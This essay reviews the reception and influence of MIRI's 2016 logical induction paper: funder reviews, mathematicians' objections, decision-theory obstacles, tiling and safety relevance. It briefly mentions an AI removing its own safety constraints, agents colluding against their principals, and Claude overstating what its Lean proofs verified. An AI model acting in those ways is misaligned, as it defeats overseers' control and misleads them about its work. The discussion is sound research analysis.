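People who call logical induction a solved problem may mean that its proofs are correct, that its criterion captures good reasoning, or that the result matters. Readers have generally accepted the proofs, and nobody seems to have found a serious error in them. Mathematicians and philosophers had more mixed views of the criterion. The best record of how people judged the result's importance comes from a funder that more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI, largely because of logical induction, but still doubted the value of MIRI's research.

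### Reviews of MIRI's earlier papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI and found its work hard to judge, so it asked for five of MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months. Its technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed four of them, including the April 2016 papers on provable patterns and on forecasting with delays. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so MIRI explained it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer. Both wrote reviews, but Open Philanthropy published reviews only of finished papers.

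The public reviews show how outsiders judged the same group's work on the same problem just before the logical induction result came out, so they contain no opinions of the result itself.

The doubts about "Inductive Coherence" in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) concern its definition more than its proofs. One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct, but saw no reason why a decision maker's probabilities should meet the paper's conditions. The reviewer also asked what someone who had to decide quickly could learn from an early guess, and whether the final probability of an undecidable sentence would be useful. Both questions apply to logical inductors too.

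Both external reviewers also objected to the algorithm's running time, which the first put at doubly exponential. Soares replied to the second that the existing ideal methods of induction couldn't be computed at all and still didn't help with mathematical conjectures, so he considered even an impractically slow algorithm progress.

The forecasting paper got worse reviews. An external reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that its main theorem depends on. In one step, the paper takes an inequality that holds for any fixed number and applies it to a number that depends on chance. The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. A second external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The two disagreed about whether the problem was new. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other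 cited a 2013 theorem that covers them and said the paper had misdescribed that theorem.

Open Philanthropy's overall impression was that MIRI's work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from a paper on proof-checking software that can reason about its own proofs. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted that the agenda would do much to reduce risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

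MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed. Soares agreed that neither April paper was compelling by itself and said the interesting part was how badly the two methods fitted together. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had similarly not expected much from "Inductive Coherence", but could imagine MIRI's attempt to reconcile its two notions of good reasoning turning into something more exciting.

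### Mathematicians and the criterion

A week after the full paper came out, Yuan (2016) welcomed it warmly in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the mathematics blog n-Category Café. Yuan hoped the work would eventually explain the informal probability arguments mathematicians use, such as Boklan and Conway's case that there are no Fermat primes beyond the five already known. A day later, a reader named Oscar Cunningham used three short paragraphs in the comments to explain the algorithm and why no efficient trader can exploit it, so the central argument was evidently not hard for a mathematician to follow.

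The most searching criticism in that discussion came from David Corfield, who had written a book on the philosophy of mathematics. He thought the paper offered very little on one of the most interesting questions in the field, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional shapes are really spheres. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, yet experts came to believe both.

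Corfield also gave a small example calculation. Someone has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that if the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test. The total chance of passing was then 50% + 10% = 60%, so confidence in the formula should rise to 50/60, or about 83%.

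Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn from analogies in one sense. Suppose an efficient program can list two series of hard statements, and the nth statement in one series is usually true when the nth in the other is. The inductor will eventually price each pair of statements about equally, except where it can do better by pricing them differently. Mike Shulman, another mathematician in the discussion, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use would fit this description, though he took the reply as some sign that the theory was relevant to them. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making creative leaps, some efficient trader presumably uses it, so the market must eventually predict at least as well as they do.

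That answer works for a long series of leaps, but Thurston's was a single case, and the criterion doesn't determine how far one analogy should move one price. Yuan defended the paper by saying that it concerns how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think, and that how human mathematicians actually think is more a matter for cognitive science. But Corfield's question was also about how one ought to think, since his 83% is a claim about what the person should believe.

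Other well-known mathematicians commented without judging the criterion. Terence Tao pointed to a different approach by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which would build a Bayesian version of complexity theory, and noted that this approach still lacked much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended the economics of bounded rationality, which takes into account the effort that thinking requires.

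In October, Aaronson (2016) called the work a "major 130-page paper" in *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his blog Shtetl-Optimized, and hoped that mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists and economists would give it the attention it deserved. MIRI pointed to both blogs in its fundraising that autumn. Aaronson's own argument about computing requirements had helped inspire the paper, so he was not a neutral judge, but he is an expert on the complexity theory it uses.

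The physicist Matt Leifer replied to Aaronson's post by denying that logical omniscience was ever a real problem. He takes the Dutch book argument to mean that people should refuse a bet if they *believe* it is sure to lose. Mathematicians can then bet rationally on the Riemann hypothesis, because they don't know whether the axioms settle it. On this reading, the laws of probability apply only as far as a person recognises the logical relations involved. For example, someone who is sure that the next car will be red or green, but not both, should add the two probabilities, even though the car may turn out to be red with green stripes. Leifer therefore sees logical induction as describing one set of conditions under which a person would reason inductively about mathematics, not as solving a problem.

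On his reading, mathematicians are not irrational. But his reading doesn't say what probability to give a claim about a digit of pi, and a person who has noticed few logical relations could choose almost any probabilities. Leifer accepts this, because he doesn't think rationality requires everyone to learn from patterns. Whether logical induction solves a problem therefore depends partly on whether one thinks a theory of rationality should give such advice, and Bayesians disagreed about that long before 2016.

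### Publication

The short version of the paper appeared at TARK 2017, a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge that draws computer scientists, philosophers, logicians and economists. Its acceptance means that specialists outside MIRI found the definition and main results worth presenting. The short version couldn't include all the proofs in the 130-page manuscript, so the referees can't have checked them all from that version alone.

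Garrabrant and colleagues posted the full paper as a preprint on 12 September 2016 and a fifth version on 7 December 2020. MIRI said in 2016 that it was submitting the paper to journals, but no journal version seems to have appeared, and Kusum still cited the preprint in 2026.

Confidence in the proofs therefore rests mostly on the judgment of people who have read them. This is good evidence that a logical inductor exists, because the argument is short and others have restated it, including Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh in 2024. The many longer proofs about calibration, self-knowledge and other properties have probably had fewer careful readers. An outside reviewer found gaps in the forecasting paper earlier that year, so a full journal review would have been useful.

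### The 2017 grant

On 16 October 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a second grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years for general support (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the 2016 rate, and the total was larger than the $3 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against granting a year earlier.

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* described the grant as by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. The yearly amount was half of what MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and find matching support.

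One of the two main reasons Open Philanthropy gave for acting sooner than it had expected was that it had by then made several other grants in AI safety. It therefore worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy's other reason was "a very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding, as did the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who fit this description equally well and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

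Open Philanthropy said it would not normally offer a laboratory a grant of this size because of one such review. This review counted for more because Open Philanthropy already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, unusual perspective and history in the field, but had lacked a way to judge its technical quality. The balance of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

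Open Philanthropy was betting on a small chance of a large benefit, which is consistent with most of its advisers remaining unconvinced. The review is evidence that a strong researcher outside MIRI admired the result, but it is one opinion, and Open Philanthropy gave it so much weight partly because the reviewer was interested in AI safety. Without the text of the review, nobody else can tell whether the reviewer admired the difficulty of the mathematics, the choice of criterion or its likely use.

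### Who uses it now

Most recent work that takes up logical induction comes from people interested in AI safety. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) belongs to a line of research that Christiano, who had heard the result in person in 2016, began with co-authors in 2022. This research tries to formalise estimates made without proof, treating two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't. For example, a person could estimate the number of twin primes below a million by treating "n is prime" and "n+2 is prime" as independent, then correct the estimate on noticing that n and n+2 are always both odd or both even.

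The 2024 paper distinguishes this approach from logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. A logical inductor may come to rely on a good formula for twin primes because of its record, whereas the heuristic approach is meant to follow the reasons for the estimate. That is close to what Corfield had asked for. So even researchers who know the 2016 result well think it leaves out an important part of mathematical judgement.

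*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, mentions logical induction when discussing programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other side will. Such a program either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, whereas probabilities would allow degrees of confidence in between. The text presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign those probabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying the question is closed.

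Kusum, whose predictor is a rival in some respects, compares it with logical induction and also cites MIRI researchers' work on reflective oracles.

In the philosophy of probability, by contrast, Mercier and colleagues connected their 2026 results to the debate on logical omniscience through Hacking, Garber and a 2021 article by Richard Pettigrew, but did not cite the 2016 logical induction paper. They may not have known about it, or may not have thought it relevant. Ten years after MIRI announced its answer, specialists could publish on nearly the same question without having to assess it.

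## Did it unlock the problems it was expected to help with?

Logical induction mostly did not. It gave alignment researchers a model of a limited reasoner that a few still use. But they most wanted help with how such a reasoner should make decisions, and that question is still open ten years later.

When MIRI announced the result, Soares thought there was a good chance it would lead to new work in decision theory, game theory and the study of systems that reason about themselves. He was "cautiously optimistic" that it would also help with counterfactual reasoning (reasoning from a false premise). In a footnote, he added that it might help AI systems learn what people want by watching them, since people often miscalculate.

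Andrew Critch, the co-author who gave the August 2016 talk, had not expected anyone to solve logical uncertainty in this way for at least a decade. In the slides from Garrabrant and colleagues, he suggested that the same sort of work might solve decision theory and logical counterfactuals, which had also seemed out of reach.

### An agent that acts on market prices

Decision theory usually defines a rational choice as the action with the highest expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. Calculating this requires a probability for each payoff given each action. A logically omniscient agent that runs on a deterministic program can't supply all of these, because it already knows which action its program will take. Every other action has probability 0, and a probability given an event of probability 0 is undefined. A logical inductor doesn't determine in advance what the program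 will do, so its prices might supply the missing probabilities.

Suppose an agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Logical inductor decision theory tells it to do the following:

1. Look up the price of "the agent takes the ten". This is a claim about the output of a program, so the market can price it.
2. Look up the price of "the agent takes the ten and gets $10", and divide it by the price from step 1. The result is the probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the ten.
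3. Do the same for every other payoff, multiply each payoff by its probability, and add them up to get the expected payoff of taking the ten.
4. Repeat this for the five, and take whichever bill has the higher expected payoff.

With sensible prices, the agent expects $10 from the ten and $5 from the five, so it takes the ten.

### Actions the agent never takes

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant showed that the prices need not be sensible, even if the agent faces the same choice every day forever. He describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets every day that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the five.

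The trader was right about the five. Its bet about the ten costs it nothing, because a conditional bet is void when its condition is false. The trader makes the bet by selling one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" and buying a fraction of a share of "the agent takes the ten". The fraction is the first share's price divided by the second's, so the purchase costs what the sale brings in. When the agent takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless, and the trader has neither gained nor lost money on the bet. It can make the same bets the next day, and the agent never finds out that the ten was worth $10.

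One reader pointed out that this case is easy to fix. A one-line proof shows that taking the ten pays $10, so an inductor would avoid the mistake if it gave proved claims probability 1 and always followed the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But the two bills only illustrate the problem. Logical inductors are meant for cases where the agent can't prove what an action would lead to and has to learn from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes.

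Another reader asked whether the trouble came only from one unusually rich trader. The reply was that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often look at the worst case. Garrabrant's argument therefore shows that a logical inductor can mislead an agent like this forever, but not how often that would happen.

A common fix in machine learning is exploration, in which the agent occasionally picks an action at random. The rich trader then loses money on days when the agent happens to take the ten, and Garrabrant's agent learns to take the ten almost every day. But an agent that makes many decisions might do something disastrous while exploring. Garrabrant thought a bigger problem was that taking an action at random can have different results from choosing it, especially when someone else is predicting the agent.

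His example resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects a person to leave a smaller sum behind. In a version with made-up numbers, the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the five". It explores often enough that it takes the bill it doesn't prefer on 1% of days.

| | Bonus | Payoff from the five | Payoff from the ten |
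|---|---|---|---|
| Agent usually takes the five | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| Agent usually takes the ten | $1 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the five earns about $104 a day, and one that usually takes the ten earns about $11. But the market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the bonus on any given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The ten therefore pays $5 more in both cases, so the agent learns to take it and ends up earning about $11 a day.

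Garrabrant argued that an agent like this would also learn to betray a partner who was trying to imitate it. The partner couldn't predict the agent's random betrayals, so betrayal would always look profitable to the agent.

### A secret bit

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when the agent knows something that a predictor doesn't. Suppose a random bit is 0 or 1 each day, and the agent sees it immediately. The predictor learns the bit only much later, but can accurately forecast what the agent would do in either case. The agent again takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also receives $100 if the predictor expects it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

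An agent that always takes the ten gets $10 a day. An agent that takes the five on 0 days and the ten on 1 days gets $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. Yet an agent that looks at the bit before deciding will always take the ten. On a 0 day, taking the five would lose it $5 and win no bonus. On a 1 day, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0 day.

Garrabrant thought this problem was common outside puzzles. Someone who sometimes has a secret may refuse to answer questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Much of poker works the same way.

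It also matters for agents that can change their own code. Before seeing the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the five on days when the bit is 0, so it would replace its decision theory with another if it could. Garrabrant considered this a bad sign for any decision theory, and thought it would make the resulting agent especially hard to understand.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids the problem by having the agent choose a complete policy using its starting probabilities and keep to it whatever it observes. A logical inductor has no suitable starting probabilities, because its criterion allows any prices on the first day and its later prices don't come from updating a fixed prior.

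Researchers have kept trying to combine this idea with learning. The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, collects proposals from 2023 onwards in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it sees. Demski and Martin Soto also worked on an updateless theory for logically uncertain agents but had published none of it by late 2024.

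Infra-Bayesianism, a different approach that grew out of Kosoy's work on incomplete models, works with policies directly and doesn't use logical inductors. It describes an agent's uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests such an agent on Newcomb's problem. The open box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy but is not always accurate. Leaving the $1 is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent consistently found the best policy, but the experimenters gave it full information about the rewards, so it didn't have to work out under logical uncertainty what its choice would lead to.

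### Does a reasoner need a prior?

In early 2018, Sam Eisenstat found a way to reason about logic that does start from a prior. It solved an earlier problem, in which someone could push a Bayesian reasoner's probability for a sentence up or down at will by choosing which true implications to prove. Demski explains the method in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

Eisenstat's reasoner treats sentences as if they were drawn one at a time, at random, from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a nonzero probability. Any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" is discarded. When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner updates on that sentence having come next in the sequence.

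This limits how far anyone can push the probability of an unsettled sentence φ. Since φ might be the next sentence drawn, its probability is always at least μ(φ), and since its negation might be drawn instead, its probability is never more than 1 − μ(¬φ). Demski also shows that the probabilities converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences nature eventually reveals, not on their order.

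The guarantee is weak, though. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version, noted that the chances in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above, say, one in a million. Someone could still push the probabilities of all the others almost anywhere. The reasoner also assumes throughout that nature draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't notice if someone shows it only certain kinds of sentence. Demski called logical induction "still the gold standard" for logical uncertainty, and Eisenstat's method is an alternative that doesn't build on it.

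Demski concluded instead from the 2016 result that a good reasoner needn't work like a Bayesian with a prior. In a talk on radical probabilism, Demski called that philosophy "more or less the same insight" and credited it mainly to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that Jeffrey denied both that there is an ideal starting point for learning and that only learning something for certain can justify a change of belief. A logical inductor fits this description well, since its prices can change on a day when no new proof arrives. Philosophers had this idea decades before 2016, and logical induction contributed a worked-out mathematical example.

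*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treated decision theory as part of a larger problem, which is that an agent inside the world it reasons about is made of parts that can be modified and can work against each other. It divided the problem into four topics: decision theory, world-models, delegating to other agents, and keeping an agent's own parts from pursuing different goals. MIRI lists Garrabrant's 2017 post as reading for the decision theory topic. *Embedded Agency* was an influential description of open problems, including the obstacles to logical inductor decision theory.

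### Judging advice by its results

The most complete theory of choice to come out of this work no longer requires the agent to consider what would happen if it acted differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a small problem to explain why. An agent can take a sure 50 cents, or a box that contains $1 if the agent's own program takes the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent knows it will take the 50 cents, it also knows the box holds $1, so it should take the box. If it knows it will take the box, it should take the 50 cents. So no agent can both know its own choice and make the best one in this problem.

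Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards for the options it didn't pick are left undefined. The agent gets advice from a set of hypotheses, each of which can be any efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

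- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If it keeps rejecting a hypothesis forever, it must have good reason. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose taking the ten gives a reward of 1 and taking the five gives 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate of its reward must be 1, and because it can't overestimate on average, it has to take the ten nearly all the time. In the market, a rich trader could interfere by betting that an option nobody takes is worthless. That can't happen here, because a hypothesis can only estimate the reward for following its own recommendation.

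The main theorem is that a computer can meet this standard. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. A further theorem shows that, apart from trivial cases, the agent can't meet the standard within the same limit as its hypotheses.

The algorithm is an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so each eventually gets another chance. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit, but the amount paid to all hypotheses together in a round shrinks toward zero.

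The agent therefore learns to take the sure 50 cents, and in Newcomb's problem it learns to leave the small sum behind. Offered a choice between 60 cents and a dollar that depends on a distant binary digit of pi, it learns to take the 60 cents if nobody can predict such digits efficiently. Like logical induction, though, the theory doesn't guarantee what the agent will have learned by any given date. With the example allowance, the tenth hypothesis would need about 10<sup>43</sup> rounds before its allowance alone added up to one full reward.

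The theory doesn't solve the problem of the secret bit either, since it aims only at the best reward in the current round. On a 0 day, the advice to take the $10 always yields the promised reward, so the agent should end up following it and losing the $100 on other days.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that logical induction partly inspired their theory, but they don't use its prices. They considered an agent that maximises expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, and rejected it because of Garrabrant's problem with untaken actions. Random exploration would help, but they didn't want a theory that required rational agents to act randomly. They conjecture that logical inductors plus some randomness could be used to build agents that meet their criterion, and leave open whether a stronger criterion would also make the agent's beliefs coherent. Their theory of repeated decisions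 partly fulfilled the hope for decision theory, though without using a logical inductor. It didn't fulfil the hope for counterfactuals, because it avoids them.

### Games between limited players

The 2016 slides list results from economics that assume logically omniscient players, including Nash equilibrium, the efficient market theory and several theorems about designing auctions and voting systems. Critch expected models of limited reasoners to extend these fields.

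*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* includes one such result. When two of its agents play the same game against each other many times, they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, they can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle into patterns barely better than constant betrayal, so the theorem doesn't determine how two such agents would behave.

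Four years after the talk, Critch co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of AI safety research. According to the survey, logical inductor theory provided no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no usable estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a task. An economist predicting how two limited firms will bargain would want both.

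In 2026, *Math for AI safety* still describes the possible designs for agents that can read each other's code as almost entirely unexplored, and warns that such agents might collude against the people they work for.

Other recent work on agents that reason about each other uses reflective oracles, as Kusum's predictor does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses one to model agents whose possible worlds contain agents like themselves. The hoped-for progress in game theory has amounted to a few theorems, nothing like the rebuilt economics that Critch imagined.

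### Trusting a successor

Logical induction helped most with reflection, a system's reasoning about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. But MIRI originally worried about agents that build or rewrite other agents, and trusting a successor's beliefs is only part of trusting what it will do.

Researchers call this the tiling problem. A property tiles if an agent that has it will choose to keep it when the agent can modify itself or build a successor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, from late 2024, Demski argues that tiling matters even for an AI system that nobody intends to let rewrite itself. If the system would remove its own safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets the chance.

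Demski writes that reflective oracles don't solve this problem because an agent with such an oracle can foresee everything its successor will do, and it is easy to trust an agent you can predict exactly. Logical inductors are more realistic because they can't foresee everything. Demski reports a "limited tiling result" for a decision theory based on them, which he credits to a colleague.

The result compares an agent that keeps making its own choices with one that lets another algorithm choose for a while. If the agent's utility depends less and less on what happens far in the future, a temporary handover eventually makes almost no difference, so the agent is nearly indifferent for a trivial reason. The utility has to be rescaled for the comparison to be informative. Also, a trader may be unable to find the right sentence to bet on if the other algorithm's choices are too hard to compute.

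Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He has since published two papers through ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. *Understanding Trust*, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. The follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026.

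The theorem in the earlier paper seems to assume logical omniscience, an assumption that logical induction was meant to remove. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unreviewed notes, describes it as a proof that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has coherent probabilities and is logically omniscient. The notes try to replace omniscience with a condition on a logical inductor, but someone else needs to check that attempt before anyone relies on it.

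Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling something closer to what happens in AI companies, according to *Abram Demski*, his page for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and a second to represent the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

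In 2026 Demski described two months of work on this with Anson Berns in *What comes with cheap math*. They adapted an existing account of when one person should defer to another's judgment, and had Anthropic's Claude write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Demski hadn't yet read the Lean proofs, and had several times found large gaps between Claude's claims and what Lean had verified. He expected that more remained.

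He also listed what the model leaves out. Its agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updatelessness, so both of Garrabrant's obstacles from 2017 remain. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. Of the hopes for logical induction, it came closest to meeting the one about reflection, but the part about successors is still a research project with very few people working on it.

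### Learning from people who make mistakes

Soares illustrated the last of the 2016 hopes with a chess player who makes an avoidable losing move. A program that learns people's preferences from their behaviour shouldn't conclude that the player wanted to lose. But if it models the player as logically omniscient, it can hardly avoid that conclusion, because such a player would have seen the loss coming. Soares hoped that modelling the player as a limited reasoner would let the program allow for the mistake.

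Nobody seems to have built such a preference learner around a logical inductor, and the logical induction criterion offers little help in building one. It doesn't constrain beliefs on the day of the game, so a single bad move is equally compatible with a player who wanted to lose and a player who hadn't found a better one. A useful model would need to predict which mistakes a person is likely to make after thinking for three minutes.

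In his recent work, Demski considers the related problem of how people should give an AI system feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers. He notes that the standard approach to learning human values assumes people already know their own values. He has proposed extending logical induction so that its traders have values as well as beliefs, and in late 2024 he called his ideas for the most ambitious parts of that programme "murky and speculative".

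## Has it made any AI system safer?

Nobody has shown that logical induction has made an AI system safer, and no safety technique in use seems to derive from it. The algorithm is far too slow to run inside a working system, and MIRI never meant it to be used that way, so the fairer question is whether the theory has indirectly helped people understand or design AI systems. People were already arguing about whether it could before MIRI published the result.

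### The advisers' doubts

In January 2015, MIRI claimed that developing the tools for building "highly reliable artificial reasoners" would require a better theory of logical uncertainty. The technical advisers Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 generally didn't believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach.

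They agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

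The advisers' reviews help explain the doubt. One adviser, reviewing MIRI's paper on proof-checking software, thought people would probably have to train AI systems to reason well and then test whether they were reliable. Another thought the paper would matter mainly if future systems reasoned by explicit rules, which was not where AI seemed to be heading.

An adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence", the April 2016 paper on provable patterns, argued that a system can miss a pattern and still be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure about whatever it can't prove. The adviser also argued that a system meeting the paper's conditions might be dangerous, because those conditions allow it to be certain of something it hasn't proved as long as more computing would correct it. The logical induction criterion has the same gap, since it allows any prices for any finite number of days.

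The adviser wanted more research like double Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard way for a program to learn from trial and error how much reward to expect. It systematically overestimates rewards because it uses the highest estimates, which are often the ones that are too high. Double Q-learning corrects this and improved the performance of systems built on neural networks. Soares agreed that such research was worth doing, but he expected the machine learning community to make progress on it, so he thought MIRI could contribute more elsewhere.

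### MIRI's reply

Soares still argued that any capable system would face questions it couldn't fully work out, whether or not it was built on logic. He described the whole AI problem as one of logical uncertainty. In this picture, a function takes an action and returns how good the world would be if the AI system took it. The system needs an action with a high value, but it can't compute the function, so it has to guess the results of calculations it can't finish.

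He also argued that a system couldn't avoid the problem by relying on rules of thumb, because if the rules approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work very well either.

Soares and the advisers agreed that people probably won't have a principled understanding of how early smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and he expected it to be much harder than they did. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI people build first.

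That last hope looks weaker now, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 are products of deep learning, the case in which the advisers thought MIRI's work least likely to help. Soares could still be right that such systems are very hard to align. But even if every capable system faces logical uncertainty, as he argues, it doesn't follow that its designers need a theory of it. A neural network can learn from many examples to guess what a program will output, and no one can use the 2016 criterion to tell which of its guesses to distrust today.

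MIRI's researchers hadn't expected quick results either. In an email that Soares published with his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that gains in safety from deployable solutions "may be a long time coming". He expected that the techniques that eventually carry over to real systems would have very simple cores, without the complicated parts of the mathematics.

MIRI (2016) responded to the reviews by pointing out that the two criticised papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction. This was a good answer to the complaint that MIRI had made little progress, but it didn't address the doubt about relevance. Open Philanthropy still had that doubt when it increased its support in 2017.

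### A one-in-ten chance

Dewey, the Open Philanthropy program officer who had heard the result in person, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In 2017 he gave his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of the agenda that includes logical uncertainty and tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles.

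Dewey thought the best case for this research was that designers should understand advanced AI systems before building them. According to this argument, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how the system ought to reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey accepted much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could lead to catastrophe, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide the needed understanding.

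One reason was the lack of precedent. Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest existing theories were Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter based on it. Neither seemed to have been of practical use, though two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work. He also noted that someone could in theory describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff's method without learning anything useful about how the network works or might fail.

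Dewey also took into account that few AI researchers supported the work. He was careful about this evidence, because he believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers had examined the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who thought well of the rest of the work.

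His remaining reason was that he saw a better option in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This idea drew heavily on Christiano, who had argued that such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a very rough one would be enough for it to infer that people don't want to be killed and that it should ask when unsure. Dewey thought that if this approach worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add.

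He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He still wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing scale, because few other funders would pay for it and he respected the people who disagreed with him.

In reply, Soares compared the mistakes he worried about to a choice made by the designers of the programming language C in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. The choice looked minor, but it has been a major source of security holes for decades. He also thought a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty could be useful in the way Bayesian ideas already are in machine learning.

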